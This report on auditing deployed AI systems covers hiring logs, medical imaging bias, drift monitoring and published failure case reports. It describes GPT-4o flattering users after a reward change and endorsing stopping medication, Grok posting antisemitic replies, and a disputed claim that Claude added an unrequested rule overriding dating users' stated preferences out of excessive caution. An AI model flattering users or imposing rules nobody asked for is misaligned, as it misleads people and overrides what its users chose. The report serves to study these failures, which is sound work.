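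The investigator in *AuditBench* also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, so auditors need to know how often a method raises a false alarm, which the success rates don't measure. The scoring also gave no credit for finding quirks that Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove. If the investigator found one of these but missed the planted behaviour, the audit counted as a failure.

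## Records of decisions made by deployed systems

A natural bias of a few percentage points may show up in the logs of a system that has made thousands of decisions. Researchers can use these logs to compare how often the system selected people from different groups, without planting a fault or inventing résumés.

Logs are harder to interpret than controlled tests. Applicants from two groups differ in many ways, so a gap in selection rates may come from the system or from the applicants. A log also usually holds one decision per case, made by one version of the system, so it can't show whether a tiny change would have reversed the decision.

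### How pooled figures mislead

The usual measure in hiring is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for each of two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate / higher rate |
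|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 80% | 50% | 0.625 |
| Both jobs | 65% | 65% | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the pooled ratio is 1.0. The preference for group A in job 2 doesn't help the members of group A who were rejected for job 1.

Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the selection rate is 80% for both groups in one job and 40% for both groups in another. If 800 members of group A apply for the harder job and 200 for the easier one, and group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 48% for group A and 72% for group B, a ratio of 0.67.

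### Hiring decisions from one vendor

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All the applications went through one vendor, pymetrics.

Applicants to pymetrics play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and the system recommends those above 0.5. The researchers count everyone else as rejected, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and employers could not have read them all.

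They calculated impact ratios for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. In the table, the pooled ratio compares each group's overall selection rate with that of white applicants, the group with the highest rate.

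| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

All the pooled ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but 82 individual positions had adverse impact against Black applicants. That count is after a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, or about four of the 82. Without the correction, the count would be 136.

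The 82 positions were popular and received 39,986 applications from Black candidates, 26% of all applications from that group. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, misreports the 26% as a share of applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one of these positions was 30.7%. If the system had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions as often as it recommended the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have passed.

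Even grouping similar jobs hid most of the problem. Among the occupational groups, only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. Pooling could therefore hide problems in public audits too, and the official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool data this way.

An earlier analysis by pymetrics had pooled the data and found no ratio low enough to prompt scrutiny. The company also says it tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had been trained with constraints against adverse impact. Those constraints may have worked on the data used to build the models but not on the people who later applied for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms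 to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Rejection from every position

Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same people were rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 people who applied to exactly ten, 4%, or about 21 people, received none.

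Some people will fail everywhere by bad luck, so the researchers compared these rates with a baseline in which every decision is independent. If position j rejects a share rⱼ of its applicants, the chance of rejection from all k positions is then

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

The system rejected 41.8% of applications on average. At that rate, if rejections were independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would be rejected all four times. The researchers' baseline is more exact because it uses the rejection rate of each position. The observed share of applicants rejected every time was above that baseline for every number of applications they examined.

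One reason is that the system reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, so different models score much of the same data. Also, 42 models served positions at more than one employer, and an applicant to two positions that share a model gets the same score for both. If someone plays badly because of a headache, applying to more employers does little to average out the error.

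Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, rejection from every company was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

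This comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier experiment made its invented applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, which can produce an excess of people rejected everywhere even when employers don't share a vendor. Suppose that half the applicants are strong, and that employers independently reject 20% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones. The average rejection rate is 42%, close to the real rate, but 8.5% of people who apply to four positions are rejected by all four. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't determine how much of the excess comes from the vendor's system and how much from differences between applicants.

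However, they could test whether any applicant was rejected by every model. Because the same game results always give the same score, pymetrics could run 495 models on 939 of the applicants. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models. The researchers then restricted each person to models that had assessed other applicants to the same jobs, to approximate the jobs that person might realistically seek. It took 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

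The data are old and come from one vendor with an unusual method. The paper describes the models only as machine-learning classifiers, so some or all may not have been neural networks. The results are therefore better evidence about how to analyse decisions than about how biased current networks are.

Race was also missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers expect they undercounted the people affected, because they had to exclude positions with too little data. But the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't. Adverse impact isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, because US law can accept a selection method that serves a business need.

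### A health score with the wrong target

A finer breakdown could expose the bias in the hiring data. But a breakdown of accuracy can miss bias if the outcome the model predicts is itself biased. The best-known example is the health-cost score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which Ferrara later listed as a butterfly effect.

Health systems used the score to choose patients for extra care. It predicted a patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. As *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* explains, less money had been spent on Black patients than on others who were about as ill, so the score rated their needs as lower.

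In a simplified case, two patients are equally ill, but one has good access to care and will cost $8,000 next year, while the other will cost $5,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly still puts the first patient ahead of the second for extra help, so making the model more accurate can't solve this.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing similarly ill patients, which required health records as well as scores and costs. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that replacing cost as the target would have raised Black patients' share of the extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and the researchers warned that the results might not apply elsewhere. They later developed a fairer version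 of the score.

### Missed diagnoses in chest X-rays

Hospitals rarely publish logs of neural networks' decisions about their patients. The closest substitute is a public archive of X-rays. Researchers can run a network on the images and compare its output with the recorded diagnoses.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used three US archives containing 707,626 images to measure the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the network labels as healthy. In the largest archive, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people insured by Medicaid, the US programme for those on low incomes.

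The researchers averaged the results of five training runs with different seeds, so one unlucky run can't explain the gaps. The groups with more missed diseases also had fewer false alarms, so the network seems to have labeled these patients healthy too often. If it had only been less accurate for these groups, both kinds of error should have been more common.

The pattern differed in the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where the network missed more diseases in men and in people over 80. That archive comes from a research hospital that admits patients selectively, and its test set had few patients over 80.

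Newer networks still have such gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays and written reports instead of disease labels. On 666 images from the CheXpert archive, it was about as accurate as three radiologists, or better, for several conditions, but its accuracy varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. A hospital that compared only average accuracy would have considered the network at least as good as the radiologists.

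Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of three existing image networks in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. With BiomedCLIP, one of the three, the underdiagnosis rate on CheXpert was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and 9.5 points higher for Black than for white patients. The rate was nearly the same for both sexes. On the NIH archive, the gaps were smaller and followed a different pattern, so a hospital can't assume a result from another hospital applies to its own patients.

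#### Why younger patients may fare worse

A network may miss more disease in young patients because disease is rarer among them. Suppose a mark on an X-ray is six times as common in sick people as in healthy ones, and that 5% of young patients and 40% of old patients have the disease. Among patients with the mark, the probability of disease is 24% for the young and 80% for the old. A network that can estimate age from the image, and labels patients as sick above 50%, will label the young ones healthy and the old ones sick. This rule makes the fewest mistakes overall, but most of the sick young patients with the mark will go home untreated.

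Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*, a network was used to detect obstructed airways from chest X-rays. Among patients who had obstruction, its detection rate was 46 percentage points lower for those aged 18 to 44 than for those aged 65 to 74, but it also gave the younger group fewer false alarms. Obstruction was less common in the younger group.

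Askari and Golnari tested the role of demographic information more directly by removing what a linear classifier could extract about age, race and sex from the image networks' output, then training new classifiers. The gap for patients under 40 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but only from 13.6 to 10.1 points with RAD-DINO, a network specialized in radiology. Overall performance fell only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.02 in AUC. For patients over 80, however, BiomedCLIP's underdiagnosis rate went from 2.7 points below that of the largest age group to 3.5 points above it. These averages come from only three runs.

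The amount of demographic information in a network doesn't predict the size of its gaps between groups, though. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building a classifier on RAD-DINO. The most complex method was the most accurate on all eight findings tested, raising the AUC for pneumonia from 0.79 to 0.86, but it widened some gaps and narrowed others. A version that used only early layers contained the least information about race and had some of the largest gaps. As with the probes in the previous section, finding information in a network doesn't show how the network uses it.

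#### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, object that researchers can't tell from image archives like these whether a network is biased. Researchers usually split one archive at random into training and test images, so both sets contain the same kinds of errors.

Suppose 100 women in the test set have a disease, but doctors recorded it in only 80. A network that learned to copy the doctors flags those 80 and calls the other 20 healthy. It misses nobody according to the records, but it actually misses a fifth of the sick women. Errors in the records can also make a gap between groups appear where none exists. For example, if doctors wrongly recorded some healthy women as sick, a network that correctly calls them healthy will appear to miss sick women.

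Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be biased. Software produced the labels from doctors' reports, and nobody had checked whether it works equally well for every group. The underdiagnosis gaps are therefore good evidence that the networks' outputs differ from the labels more for some groups, but weaker evidence about how many diseases the networks missed.

### What is missing from the records

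Researchers often can't calculate a gap because the records don't include each person's group. The NIH archive, for example, has no data on race. Companies may also avoid collecting such data for privacy reasons, which protects applicants but makes it harder to find out whether a system disadvantages them.

Records can also lack outcomes. A lender learns whether people repay only if it gives them a loan. If its network approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of those 600 repay, the lender knows that 5% of its approvals were mistakes, but it can't tell whether 20 or 300 of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid. If the network wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from one group, the repayment records won't show it. Impact ratios avoid this problem because they are calculated from the decisions alone, but for the same reason they can't show whether a difference between groups was justified.

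Even complete records may cover too few people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two selection rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. Telling 50% from 30% takes about 90 cases per group, and telling 50% from 40% takes about 385. Telling 50% from 47% takes about 4,350. If one group makes up only 3% of applicants, about 2,240 of its members are enough, because the other group is so large, but collecting them takes about 75,000 applications in total. Paired-input tests need far fewer cases, but a log contains no such pairs.

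Bommasani and colleagues could have missed serious bias in the hiring data for positions with few applicants. In a position with 15 applicants from each of two groups, selection rates would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to count as significant, even before the correction for multiple tests.

Medical studies have the same difficulty. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compared an AI system with human readers on scans of 45,602 women and found no notable differences between subgroups. But 25 of the 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 cancers. Among the 35 cancers in the subgroup scanned on Siemens machines, the AI arm found two fewer than the human arm, a difference of 5.7 percentage points.

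Small subgroups can also make gaps look larger than they are, especially when researchers report the largest of many gaps. In the CheXzero study, Yang, Liu and colleagues examined 48 findings in a Spanish archive. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 percentage points, for multiple nodules, with a reported margin of error of about 2 points. But the archive had only 102 such cases, so ordinary sampling error would be well over 10 points in either direction, and the published margin seems far too narrow. The age gaps are more convincing as a general pattern, because they exceeded 20 points for 45 of the 48 findings.

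### Searching for weak subgroups

Researchers have to choose which groups to compare, and may overlook one on which the network fails, such as X-rays from portable machines or applicants who changed careers. They have therefore developed programs that search for error slices, which are subgroups with unusually high error rates.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) sets two requirements for an error slice. The slice's average loss must exceed the average over all cases by a chosen margin, and its cases must have enough in common for a person to understand what they are. Without the second requirement, a program could return all the network's mistakes as one subgroup. The search needs data that weren't used in training, because a network often fits its training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to find.

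*VISLIX* (2025) describes one approach, which turns each image into a list of numbers and groups images with similar lists. A person or a language model then looks for what the images have in common in a group where the model performs poorly. Another approach gives each image descriptive tags, such as an object's colour and pose, then calculates the error rate for combinations of tags. Unlike the G-AUDIT method described earlier, neither approach requires anyone to have recorded the relevant attribute beforehand.

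Researchers test how well a program searches by giving it data with a known weak subgroup and checking whether it finds that subgroup. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses two measures. Precision at 10 is the share of the program's ten most confident cases that belong to the subgroup. The other measure is the share of the subgroup that the program finds. Both are necessary because a program that returns only ten members of a 300-person subgroup has a precision of 100% but has found about 3% of the people affected.

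These programs are still hard to rank. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that the field has no standard method of evaluation, partly because some programs depend heavily on people to interpret the results. A program's success at finding a known subgroup also doesn't show how often it finds unknown ones. Auditors have the same problem with planted faults.

A wide search will also find subgroups that look bad by chance. Suppose a network is wrong in 5% of all cases and a program examines 1,000 randomly chosen subgroups of 100 cases each. About 28 of them will contain ten or more errors, at least twice the average, by chance alone. Researchers then need new cases to check which suspicious subgroups still have high error rates.

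Slices with different tags may also share a cause. When *HiBug2* used 20 images from one slice to correct a network, the results suggested that the slices weren't separate faults, so correcting one may help with others. But the search depends on correct labels, so it would have found nothing wrong with a network that predicted health costs perfectly.

### Monitoring a system in use

A network that works well when a hospital installs it may get worse as patients, equipment or treatments change. Researchers call such changes drift. Developers can monitor for drift in two main ways, by measuring the network's errors or by looking for changes in its inputs.

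Measuring errors is more direct but requires knowing the correct answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study that tracked the AUC of clinical prediction models over time and found that even very good models could deteriorate without anyone noticing. According to the review, such checks suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring because they depend on labelled data. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that the true outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable.

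Monitoring inputs gives faster warnings. A program might compare the ages of this month's patients with those in the original test data, and raise an alarm if any difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that such changes don't always affect a network's performance. Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A daily test at the usual 5% significance level would raise about 18 a year even if nothing changed.

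Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only harmful changes. Their method, D3M, uses disagreement between models. In the two-input example from the theory section, models that fit the training data equally well start to disagree once the two inputs differ, which suggests that the training data no longer determine the right answer. A change that leaves the inputs equal causes no disagreement and so no alarm.

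Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital data, and they report few false alarms when a change was harmless. However, disagreement among the models can't expose a shortcut that they all share. If every model in the invoice example relies on the scanner mark, they will all make the same mistakes when the scanners change.

Most monitoring also compares a system's current behavior with its past behavior, so a bias that was there from the start appears in both and triggers no alarm.

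A new fault in a small subgroup can also escape notice. Suppose the model in the first section's example, which had 95.2% accuracy overall, fell from 70% to 50% accuracy on the subgroup. Its overall accuracy would fall only to 94.6%, and by the formula above, detecting that drop reliably would take about 21,000 labelled cases from before the change and as many from after it. Someone who monitored the subgroup separately would need only about 90 of its cases from each period, which would occur among roughly 3,000 cases overall per period, but they would have to know in advance which subgroup to watch.

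## Case reports of failures found after release

When monitoring misses a fault, the first sign is often a complaint from a user. Some developers later publish an account of what they changed, which tests the change passed and how they found the cause. These accounts describe real systems, and their writers usually know exactly what changed, which outsiders seldom do, but the developers also decide what to leave out.

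### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, feed their anger and encourage rash decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and was given sayings that praised hunger. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

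*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account, describing a model update that increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

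An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while each of two new signals gives the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The developer combines them in a weighted average, with a weight of 1 for the main reward and 0.4 for each new signal. With only one new signal, the candid answer scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.54. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.61. Testing each signal alone would not reveal the problem. Because training keeps pushing the model towards the higher score, even a difference of 0.01 could change its behaviour a great deal.

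The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the update.

The trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to pass. Accuracy checks of the health-cost score had a similar weakness.

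OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems if necessary and to publish each update's known limitations. Simon Willison, a software developer, had criticized OpenAI's first explanation as "relatively thin", but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage and welcomed its detail on how the company tests updates (Willison, 2025).

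A later update gives some idea of whether the process improved. In October 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. OpenAI published these declines with the update, which it hadn't done in 2025. But it gave no comparative results for flattery, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers became less flattering.

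### Goblins from a personality setting

The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour within days, but a smaller learned bias can last much longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures too often.

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

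The habit of mentioning goblins grew stronger in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. These users received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage playful language. When OpenAI compared the reward's scores for answers to the same problems, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without in 76.2% of the data sets.

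This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI also used its models' output in later training, which could pass the habit on. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI gave it a written instruction to avoid these words in Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the public could read this instruction on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before OpenAI explained it.

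The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, but the case is good evidence that a reward for one narrow setting can bias a model elsewhere, as the experiments on narrow training also showed. The bias was unusually easy to diagnose because "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. No single word would reveal a slight tendency to advise certain people against applying for a loan.

### Intermittent faults in Claude

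The two OpenAI cases began in training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models, whose weights had not changed.

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. The error affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. After one message went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none.

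A second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave unsuitable tokens a high probability. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The third fault is closest to a butterfly-effect failure. Claude's software chooses each next token at random from the most probable ones. It calculated the probabilities in 16-bit arithmetic, but the compiler moved some steps to 32-bit arithmetic. As a result, the steps could give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token.

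Anthropic noticed dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

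Losing the top token can have a large effect. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%. If the software drops the first and rescales the others, their probabilities become 60% and 40%, so a token that should rarely appear becomes the most likely choice.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may miss the mistake. The company also relied too heavily on noisy tests. A routing error affecting 0.8% of requests could lower a score by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted request failed. By comparison, the choice of questions alone would give the score of a model with 80% accuracy a standard deviation of about 1.8 points on a fresh sample of 500 questions.

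Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The three faults affected different models at different rates, and the third appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

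Anthropic then switched to an exact method for finding the top tokens. It also developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

### The same difficulty seven months later

Those measures didn't prevent a similar delay in spring 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes. One was Anthropic's decision to make the model reason less by default, which it reversed after complaints.

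Another was a programming error. Anthropic meant the software to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude then continued a task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Several human and automated code reviews, automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff had not caught the error. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

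The third cause was a line in the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests before the release found no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop attributable to the limits. It withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

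As in 2025, Anthropic's tests didn't initially reproduce the problems users described. The earlier faults were in the servers and these were in the product built around the model, so the two cases aren't entirely comparable. Still, better tests of one part gave little protection against faults in another. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Willison (2026) noted that the many complaints had turned out to have real causes.

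### Old instructions in Grok

A few lines of instructions led Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on 8 July 2025, sometimes when no one had asked for them. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

According to xAI, an update late on 7 July accidentally restored discarded instructions. The company tested Grok with particular lines removed and blamed three of them. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. These lines led Grok to join in when a thread already contained hate speech. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The company later removed the old code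 and published the new system prompt.

The Grok failure only partly fits the definition of a butterfly-effect failure. The edit was short, but telling a chatbot to copy the tone of strangers' posts is a substantial change, unlike adding a space or rounding a number. The instruction overrode Grok's other rules to a surprising extent.

There are reasons to be cautious about xAI's account. Engadget's report of the statement doesn't mention any tests that the update passed before release. xAI had also deliberately changed Grok's instructions shortly before the incident. Under the new instructions, Grok was to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). The three lines may well have been the main cause, but outsiders would need to repeat xAI's experiments to rule out a contribution from the deliberate changes.

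Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check some of this. In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI removed it (Fortune, 2025). But outsiders can't predict everything a model will do from its instructions. A week after the July incident, xAI acknowledged that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when users asked what it thought, because the model inferred that it should agree with him. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes the change xAI made to stop this.

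### A biased police face search

Unlike the cases above, the next one concerns bias against a demographic group. British police use a face-recognition program from Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs. They submit a picture of an unknown person, and the program gives each stored photograph a similarity score and lists the best matches. A threshold can exclude matches with low scores.

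The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an independent test commissioned by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The laboratory used 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 photographs. With no match threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches for someone in the database, so it would have seemed almost perfect if the laboratory had measured only this.

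The bias appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, where any match above the threshold is a false positive. There were none at a threshold of 0.9, but lowering it to 0.8 raised the false positive rate to 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

The test included only 60 Black women, with roughly ten searches each, so the 9.9% is less certain than the number of searches suggests. These rates may also differ from those in police work. The police database has a different mix of people and is about 100 times as large as the test's, which gives the program more chances to find a false match.

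Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* uses internal documents to reconstruct what the police knew. The Home Office upgraded the program in 2021, and its tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men. Police chiefs received the laboratory's results in September 2024. They raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision within weeks after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

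At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false.

The public learned of the test results in December 2025. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) acknowledges that the program was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but doesn't mention that the police had raised the threshold and lowered it again. It says the program found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting the police use. In the laboratory's test, the figure at a threshold of 0.9 was 91.9%, so the police were probably using a lower threshold, where the bias can appear.

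The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but it first heard of the bias about a week before issuing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

The Home Office has since bought a different program, which it says has no statistically significant bias. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 2026), it also announced plans for an independent watchdog.

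### Who noticed, and how soon

The cases differ greatly in how long the fault lasted.

| Fault | Who noticed first | Time until the developer corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's extremist replies | xAI, from public posts | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users and OpenAI's monitoring | About 5 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Users | 15 days |
| Claude's misrouted requests | Users | 30 days, and about two more weeks to reach every platform |
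| OpenAI's creature words | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months after OpenAI first measured them |
| The police program's false matches | Official testers | Still in use more than 4 years after the 2021 upgrade |

In most cases, users noticed the chatbots' problems before the companies' tests detected them, although OpenAI's expert testers had sensed something wrong with GPT-4o. The quickest corrections came when many people could see the fault at once, as with Grok's public replies and the GPT-4o update, which gave all its users the same model. Claude's faults affected only some users, which delayed the diagnosis in both 2025 and 2026.

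The bias in the police program lasted so long for reasons other than intermittent symptoms. Police make about 25,000 searches a month, but a false match looks like any other candidate to the officer who receives it, and the person in the photograph usually doesn't know the program listed them. User complaints work best when the person who sees the output is also the person it harms. Police chiefs' decisions also contributed to the delay, since they had known about the bias for more than a year by the time the Home Office published the results.

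### What case reports leave out

Failures that nobody notices never become case reports. For example, the hiring and loan biases in the paired-input tests were too small for any applicant to notice. The published cases therefore overrepresent obvious faults, and we can't use them to judge whether subtle ones are rare.

Case reports also can't show how risky a small change is. Suppose one company makes 1,000 changes a year and another makes ten, and five go wrong at each. Both could publish five similar reports, although the risk per change is 0.5% at the first company and 50% at the second. OpenAI gives a partial count of its changes, reporting five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. But each update combined many adjustments, and OpenAI doesn't count the harmless adjustments.

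Companies have an interest in how they describe their own failures. Anthropic, for example, states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, which customers can't directly check. Customers' accounts can be just as hard to verify. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports an autumn 2026 dispute in which the head of Keeper, a dating company, accused Claude of adding a rule that ignored members' stated skin-tone preferences. He said the rule affected about 6.5% of members and that Keeper found it in an audit using another company's model. An Anthropic employee denied sabotage and attributed such behaviour to excessive caution. Keeper's head published some of the code but hadn't released the logs for a related accusation.

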